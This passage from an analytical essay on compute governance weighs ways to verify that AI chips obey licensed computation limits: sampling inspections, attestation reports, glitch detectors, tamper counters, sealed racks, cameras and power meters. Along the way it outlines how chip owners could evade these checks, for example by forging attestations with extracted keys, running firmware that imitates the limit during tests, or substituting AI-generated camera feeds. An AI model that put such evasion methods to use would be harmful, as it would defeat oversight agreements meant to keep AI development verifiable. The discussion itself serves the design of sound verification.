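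Catching smaller runs anywhere in the world would take far more work. For a run of about $10^{25}$ operations and a world stock of ten million chips, Shavit estimates 232,000 samples a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. Each inspector would have to check four or five chips per working day, which seems reasonable for reading logs but fast for finding well-repaired solder joints.

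A chip that silently enforces a limit has no usage log. If its owner ran a boot ROM exploit for a month and then restarted the chip normally, an inspector would find an undamaged chip with a working limit and no record of that month. On one of Shavit's chips, the inspector might find a snapshot from the forbidden run. If the owner had disabled the logging, the log would probably have a gap. A chip running normally would have a 5% chance of saving no snapshots in 30 days, so one empty log would be weak evidence of tampering. If ten chips were inspected and all ten logs were empty, that would be very hard to explain unless the chips had been switched off.

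An attacker who controls the start-up code can still write false entries in the log. Shavit also notes that an owner might install the logging firmware only shortly before an inspection, and suggests that chips may have to attest remotely, earlier on, that they are running it. Shavit's inspections might therefore depend on some reporting too.

### Would regular reports help?

Regular reports could cover every chip between visits, which no team of inspectors could do. If a chip stopped reporting, the authority could ask the owner to produce it. Reports from two distant places under the same chip's identity would suggest that somebody had copied its key. An outdated firmware version would also be a reason to investigate.

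Baker and colleagues suggest querying chips at random times and requiring a quick answer, so that an owner running altered firmware would not have time to restart the chip with the approved version. They also note that cryptographic systems commonly allow keys to be revoked, so a stolen key need not create a permanent weakness. When chips enforce rules without sending reports, an authority has no comparable way to notice a problem.

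But an owner who has extracted the attestation key can have another computer answer every query, so the altered chip will appear to comply. TEE.fail and DDRop both allowed such forgeries on server processors, and DDRop did so without a stolen key. Revocation doesn't help until somebody identifies the key or machine involved.

How much a clean report is worth therefore depends on how many altered chips can produce one. Suppose 1% of the chips are altered. A share $g$ of those can forge a perfect report, and the rest stop reporting. Among the chips that report compliance, the share that are altered is

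$$\frac{0.01g}{0.01g + 0.99}$$

If $g$ is 20%, a clean report lowers the chance that a chip is altered from 1% to about 0.2%. If $g$ is 100%, the chance stays at 1%. For a company with little hardware expertise, $g$ would probably be closer to 20%. It would be 100% for a state that had worked out how to extract keys and had done so for every chip it altered.

Reports could even make detection less likely if inspectors used them to choose which chips to inspect. Inspectors would visit chips that had stopped reporting, many of them just broken, and skip altered chips that sent forged reports. Choosing some chips at random, regardless of their reports, would avoid this.

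Reporting seems worth adding as long as inspections continue. Forged reports don't unlock a chip, so stealing the attestation key doesn't weaken limits that don't depend on that key. The main objections are political. Ansari argues that perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension. A report of a chip's identity, firmware version and location doesn't reveal what the chip is computing, but a government might not want a foreign authority to know where its chips are.

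Governments may object even more to giving a foreign authority the power to withhold licences. Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which a few of the owner's own chips approve the licences, while the authority monitors all communication with those chips. The authority would then know about every licence but could not refuse one. Inspectors could compare the record of licences with the fleet, but the chips would enforce only limits set by their owner.

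### Checks that keep usage private

An authority could also collect more evidence on site without receiving anything between visits. For example, a detector could blow a fuse, as described earlier, and inspectors could read it during a visit.

Even a poor detector might be good enough for this, because many glitching attacks take hundreds of attempts. On AMD's processors, at best about one attempt in 500 succeeded. If a detector noticed only 1% of attempts, the chance that it would record at least one of 500 is

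$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99\%$$

An owner could need fewer attempts by first finding the right settings on spare chips. Once the settings were known, the glitch on the Tegra X2 usually worked within two seconds, so there might be very little to record. A glitch or laser pulse that the detector missed would leave no record.

A boot ROM exploit doesn't trigger a glitch detector, so catching it would take a different kind of record. Baker and colleagues suggest a counter that can't be decreased and advances with every clock cycle the device runs without properly signed firmware. The counter would catch a boot ROM exploit only if a separate circuit checked the signature. If it relied on the boot ROM's own check, the attacker could make altered firmware look approved.

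The chip could also keep a permanent total of its operations. If the authority had issued $L$ licences for $A$ operations each, an inspector would know that a chip had escaped the limit if its total exceeded

$$L \times A$$

The total would show how much the chip had computed but not what it had computed. It could expose glitches, laser faults and boot ROM exploits, as long as the attack left the counter working. Firmware must not be able to change the total, which rules out simply reusing the performance counters in today's GPUs.

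Inspectors could instead test the limit directly, by letting a chip's licence run out and measuring its speed. Under RAND's offline licensing scheme, the speed should drop to about 1% of normal, a change so large that measurement errors would cause few false alarms. With Petrie's blocks, the computation should fail. Petrie assumed two licences per block per day, so inspectors might have to keep a chip busy for about half a day before its allowance ran out.

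This challenge test would catch an implant or altered firmware that ignored the licence, however the owner had installed it, if the alteration was still active. But a chip that slowed down during the test might still be able to run fast, because an owner who controlled the firmware could program it to imitate the limit when a licence expired during a visit. Inspectors would do best to test chips that were already running, because a restart would erase any exploit that existed only in memory.

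Sealing whole racks would let inspectors check every seal instead of sampling chips, because 10,000 chips would fit in 139 racks at 72 chips per rack. The owner would have to open a rack to attach a glitching device, expose a chip to a laser, remove one for imaging or install an interposer. However, seals are easy to defeat, the racks would have to be sealed before the owner received them, and 45 replacements a year would mean opening a rack almost every week.

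Cameras would make it harder to open and reseal a rack unnoticed. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres already have security cameras, and suggest tamper-evident ones that inspectors check on site. In the server-smuggling case, surveillance cameras recorded two men preparing the replicas. A remote video feed would be less reliable because, as Avellar and Grunewald warn, an owner could replace it with an AI-generated one. According to the notes to a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), reasonable assurance would probably require some combination of tamper-proof cameras, mechanisms on the chips and inspectors on site.

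A power meter might catch an exploit that the owner sent to the accelerator through its ordinary driver, which seals and cameras would miss. Baker and colleagues propose sensors outside the chips that record measurements such as power use, which an authority could compare with the declared work. The comparison could be simpler for a limit on computation. The chips in a rack of 72 B200s can draw about 86 kilowatts, and should draw much less if their licences have expired and they are running at 1% of their speed. The meter could store only hourly totals for inspectors to read at the next visit, since finer measurements might leak secrets about the work.

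The meter would be much less useful if most of the chips had valid licences. In a fleet of 10,000 chips, 100 unlocked ones would add at most about 1% to the total power, which ordinary variation could hide. A meter on each rack would help if the unlocked chips were all in a few racks, but not if the owner spread them evenly. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that measurements from outside the chip are imprecise and suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing.
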